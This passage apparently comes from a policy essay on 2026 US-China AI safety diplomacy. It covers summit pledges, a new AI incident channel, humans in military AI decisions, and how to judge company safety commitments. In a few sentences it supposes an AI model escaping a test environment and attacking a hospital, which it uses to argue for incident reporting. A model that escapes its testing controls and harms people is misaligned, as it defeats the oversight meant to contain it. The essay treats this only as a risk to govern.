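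Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster published two principles for the talks, which observers widely took as Beijing's conditions. The first was that the two governments should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the second was that the United States should prove that its rules also bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thought the Americans had mostly met the second condition, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits. That assessment is generous, because the audits do not begin until January 2028 and Washington had not published its framework for frontier models.

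At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax" the week before. The most useful result of the meeting was a new channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

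A hotline can reduce the danger that Xiao described. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked an American hospital, officials in Beijing could explain that the attack was an accident and help stop it. But a hotline does not require a company to test the model beforehand, and does not show either government whether the other has slowed down.

The Shenzhen summit in November added little. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China's official account of the summit had one line on preventing AI's security risks and keeping the technology under human control. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

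Bessent's descriptions of the understanding on military AI leave its scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI. But Thorbecke quotes Bessent ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions", which could leave smaller ones to machines. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

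Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The AI safety dialogue has continued, and Brookings' notice for a 23 November discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), describes both the talks and the emergency channel as moving forward.

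Further progress will depend on agencies that can do the work between summits. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and act on the results, support from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". CnAISDA can bring Chinese experts into the talks, but it cannot make a Chinese company carry out what the two governments agree. The people Graylin met suggested starting with a shared vocabulary for incidents and a common set of tests. Their model was the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the American and Soviet navies, which worked even though both sides expected to remain adversaries.

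### Commitments under pressure

A safety promise has survived competition only if the company gave something up to keep it. Moonshot will be a good case to watch if the chip rule delays its next major model. It would then be under pressure to launch at once, so publishing full results on hacking and loss of control before the launch would be stronger evidence of commitment than it was in October. If Moonshot dropped the tests to save computing power, that would support the developers' claim that chip controls harm safety, but it would also show that the company's own precautions gave way easily under pressure.

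The equivalent test for Anthropic would come if its embedded evaluators reported that a model was not ready while a competitor was already selling an equally capable one. To pass, Anthropic would have to delay the release, let the evaluators say why, and accept the lost revenue. A delay while it was well ahead of competitors would be much weaker evidence that it keeps its safety commitments.

Conditional promises need more detail before anyone can judge them. A company that says it will pause if its rivals do should name those rivals and say what evidence would convince it that they had paused. Otherwise it can always say the condition has not been met. The Chinese and US governments could be equally specific about what would persuade them to slow down together.

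The incident channel offers an earlier test for governments. The next time a model escapes from a test environment, its home government could tell the other within days what went wrong and how the developer fixed it. Admitting a national champion's failure would be embarrassing, and both governments have so far been much more willing to discuss the other side's accidents.
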